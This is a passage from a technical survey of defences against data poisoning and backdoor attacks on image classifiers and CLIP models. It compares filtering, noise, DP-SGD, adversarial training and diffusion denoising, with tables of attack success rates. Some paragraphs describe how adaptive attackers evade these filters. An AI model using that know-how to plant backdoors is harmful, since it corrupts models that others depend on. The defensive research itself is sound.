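Suppose $\tau=13$ and an image has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the 20 clean examples and 0.8 to both poisons. Each poison then counts about 49 times as much as a clean example, and the score is 0.83. If the similarity to the poisons were only 0.6, the score would be 0.27 and the defender would keep the image.

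The defender can use a different extractor from the victim's, as long as it gives similar images similar features. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 for this on CIFAR-100 in about half an hour, using the same similarity formula to predict each image's class. They used this extractor against every attack. The poisons couldn't influence it because it never trained on the suspect data.

They tested three triggerless attacks and four backdoors, three of which used the image selection from *Wicked Oddities* with different triggers. The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results. Ranges cover perturbation budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 22/255.

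| Attack | Success without filtering | Success after filtering | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 15–35% | 0% | 0.3–2.0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 95–100% | 0% | 0.3–0.9 |
| Gradient matching | 75–100% | 0–5% | 4.6–5.1 |
| *Narcissus* | 91.2% | 13.1% | 2.4 |
| *Wicked Oddities*, small patch | 89.7% | 27.2% | None |
| *Wicked Oddities*, blended image | 93.8% | 46.2% | Under 0.1 |
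| *Wicked Oddities*, stripes | 93.7% | 34.0% | 0.5 |

Against the triggerless attacks, the filter found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and discarded at most 2% of the training data. These counts are better evidence of how well it works than the attacks' success rates, because the researchers may have trained the filtered models differently from the unfiltered ones, which could have weakened the attacks by itself. Deep k-NN, another filter in the comparison, found only 24 of 500 gradient-matching poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 20%. Accuracy also fell by five points, although Deep k-NN discarded just 205 images.

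On Tiny ImageNet, the method found 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons and lowered the success rate from 30% to 10%.

The 22 images the defender checks must include two poisons. If 1% of the data is poisoned, an expert who never makes a mistake would have to inspect about 200 random images on average to find them. The clean examples also need to cover all the classes evenly. When the researchers picked them at random, the filter discarded between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images.

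The researchers didn't test an attacker who knew about the method. They suggest that such an attacker could make the poisons differ more from one another, so that a defender could learn little about the rest from two verified poisons. This might also make each poison less effective.

### Filtering images with captions

Models such as CLIP learn from captions rather than class labels, so the neighbours have no labels to vote on. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) replaces the vote with a comparison of captions. It passes all the images and captions through a public CLIP model and checks whether images with similar features also have similar captions. It combines this check with other measures, such as how often a phrase recurs, and discards the image-caption pairs that rank as suspicious on several of them.

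Across 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean data. Li and colleagues adapted two of these attacks from image encoders to image-text training by pairing the poisoned images with class names. Filtering reduced the success rate of one, PoisonedEncoder, from 100% to 0%, but it also removed 10% of the clean data and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. The other, CorruptEncoder, succeeded only 0.02% of the time before filtering, so its result doesn't show whether the defence works.

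Removing most of the poisons doesn't always stop an attack. The filter found 91% of the poisoned captions from *ToxicTextCLIP*, but the attack's success rate was 93.1% before filtering and 94.0% after. In a separate test, removing every poison lowered the success rate to 1.55%.

Li and colleagues tested attackers who knew how the filter worked. One attacker changed both images and captions, and the filter found only 1% of the poisons. But these changes also cut the attack's undefended success rate from 87.4% to 8.07%. Another attacker varied the wording of the captions. The filter found 12.67% of those poisons, and the success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%.

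The filter also missed one attack's poisons at all four poisoning rates tested below 5%, which is a serious limit because many clean-label attacks poison 1% of the data or less. When the data contained no poisons, the filter still discarded 5% to 20% of it.

### Changing the training that the attacker predicted

Defenders can also leave the poisons in the data and change how the victim trains. Of these changes, random crops and flips need the least computation, and they usually improve accuracy. They sharply weakened Convex Polytope in the common benchmark, but attackers can prepare for them, as Geiping and colleagues did with gradient matching.

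Hong and colleagues compared several stronger changes on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255. The defender designs friendly noise to disturb the victim's predictions as little as possible, then adds it to the training images along with weak random noise. DP-SGD limits how much each example can change the weights and adds noise to every update. The table gives each attack's success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets.

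| Defence | Bullseye Polytope | Gradient matching | Sleeper Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (93.5%) | 65% (92.3%) | 35% (92.4%) |
| Friendly noise | 10% (90.2%) | 8% (87.6%) | 14% (87.4%) |
| DP-SGD | 7% (93.9%) | 4% (76.0%) | 5% (74.8%) |
| Adversarial training | 96% (90.3%) | 2% (66.5%) | 6% (69.0%) |
| Diffusion denoising, light noise | 0% (93.5%) | 9% (86.5%) | 17% (86.0%) |

The attackers in this comparison didn't adapt to any of the defences. Adversarial training failed against Bullseye Polytope. But Peri and colleagues had earlier found that an adversarially trained extractor stopped 98.6% of Convex Polytope attacks, though it lowered accuracy by about nine points. Their attacker had made the poisons on ordinary networks, while Hong and colleagues' attacker knew the victim's weights. The earlier success may therefore be partly due to the mismatch between the attacker's and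 victim's extractors.

A defender can create such a mismatch deliberately, even by changing only the extractor's weights. When Hong and colleagues switched to a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, without any denoising, Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 4%, but accuracy also fell from 93.5% to 85.2%. An attacker who discovers the switch can make new poisons for the new extractor if it is public. A private extractor avoids this problem, but the defender needs enough data and computing power to train a good one.

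Retraining more layers also makes the victim's features harder for attackers to predict, although polytope attackers who expected the retraining regained much of their success by matching the target's features at several layers. Those experiments don't show how much the extra training reduces accuracy, but updating every layer on a small dataset can cause overfitting.

### Removing the perturbations with a diffusion model

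A diffusion model learns to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. Hong and colleagues add random noise to every training image, which masks the attacker's small perturbation, and then remove the noise in one step with a public diffusion model. The victim trains on the resulting images. The defender doesn't need to know which images are poisons.

How much accuracy a victim loses by adding noise to the training images depends on how the victim trains. In transfer learning, light noise stopped Bullseye Polytope with almost no loss of accuracy, probably because the extractor had already learned its features from sharp images. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the attack still succeeded every time despite light noise. A victim who trains from scratch has to learn all the features from noisy images. In that setting, stronger noise lowered gradient matching's success rate to 3%, but accuracy fell to 71.9%.

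The noise also makes a mathematical guarantee possible. The defender makes many copies of the training set, each with fresh noise that the diffusion model then removes, and trains a model on each copy. The models vote on the test image. Let $\sigma$ be the strength of the noise, and suppose the defender can be confident that at least a share $p>\tfrac12$ of such models would choose the winning label. The vote then stays the same for any change to the training set smaller than

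$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, $R$ is about 0.32.

This limit applies to the total change across the whole training set. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 16/255 gives a change of

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\tfrac{16}{255}\approx 3.48$$

The guarantee in this example therefore doesn't cover even one fully perturbed poison, while the attacks used hundreds. It also doesn't cover backdoors, because the attacker changes the test input too. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 small models to calculate their certificates, and the models' accuracy fell from 92% to 58% as the noise increased. Their other experiments measured low attack success rates but didn't guarantee them. They note that the attacks failed even where they could certify nothing, so either the guarantee understates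 the protection or the attacks don't use all the perturbation they are allowed.

They didn't test an attacker who planned for the denoising. Such an attacker could treat a public diffusion model as the first stage of the victim's extractor and look for perturbations that survive it. In *ECLIPSE*, Wang et al. (2024) report that their diffusion defence held up against an attack designed to defeat it, but the attacks they studied try to lower overall accuracy rather than aim at one target. Wang et al. also object that earlier diffusion defences need a large clean dataset to train the diffusion model.

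Simpler ways of removing perturbations look just as good against attackers who don't expect them. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) reports that JPEG compression cut the success rate of gradient matching from 44% to 0% and that of *Narcissus* from 44% to 1.8%, while lowering accuracy by about five and two points respectively. Results from attacks on test images suggest that this protection may not last once attackers expect it. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), a model protected by JPEG compression was right on 40% of attacked inputs when the attacker didn't know about the compression, and on 8.3% when the attacker did.
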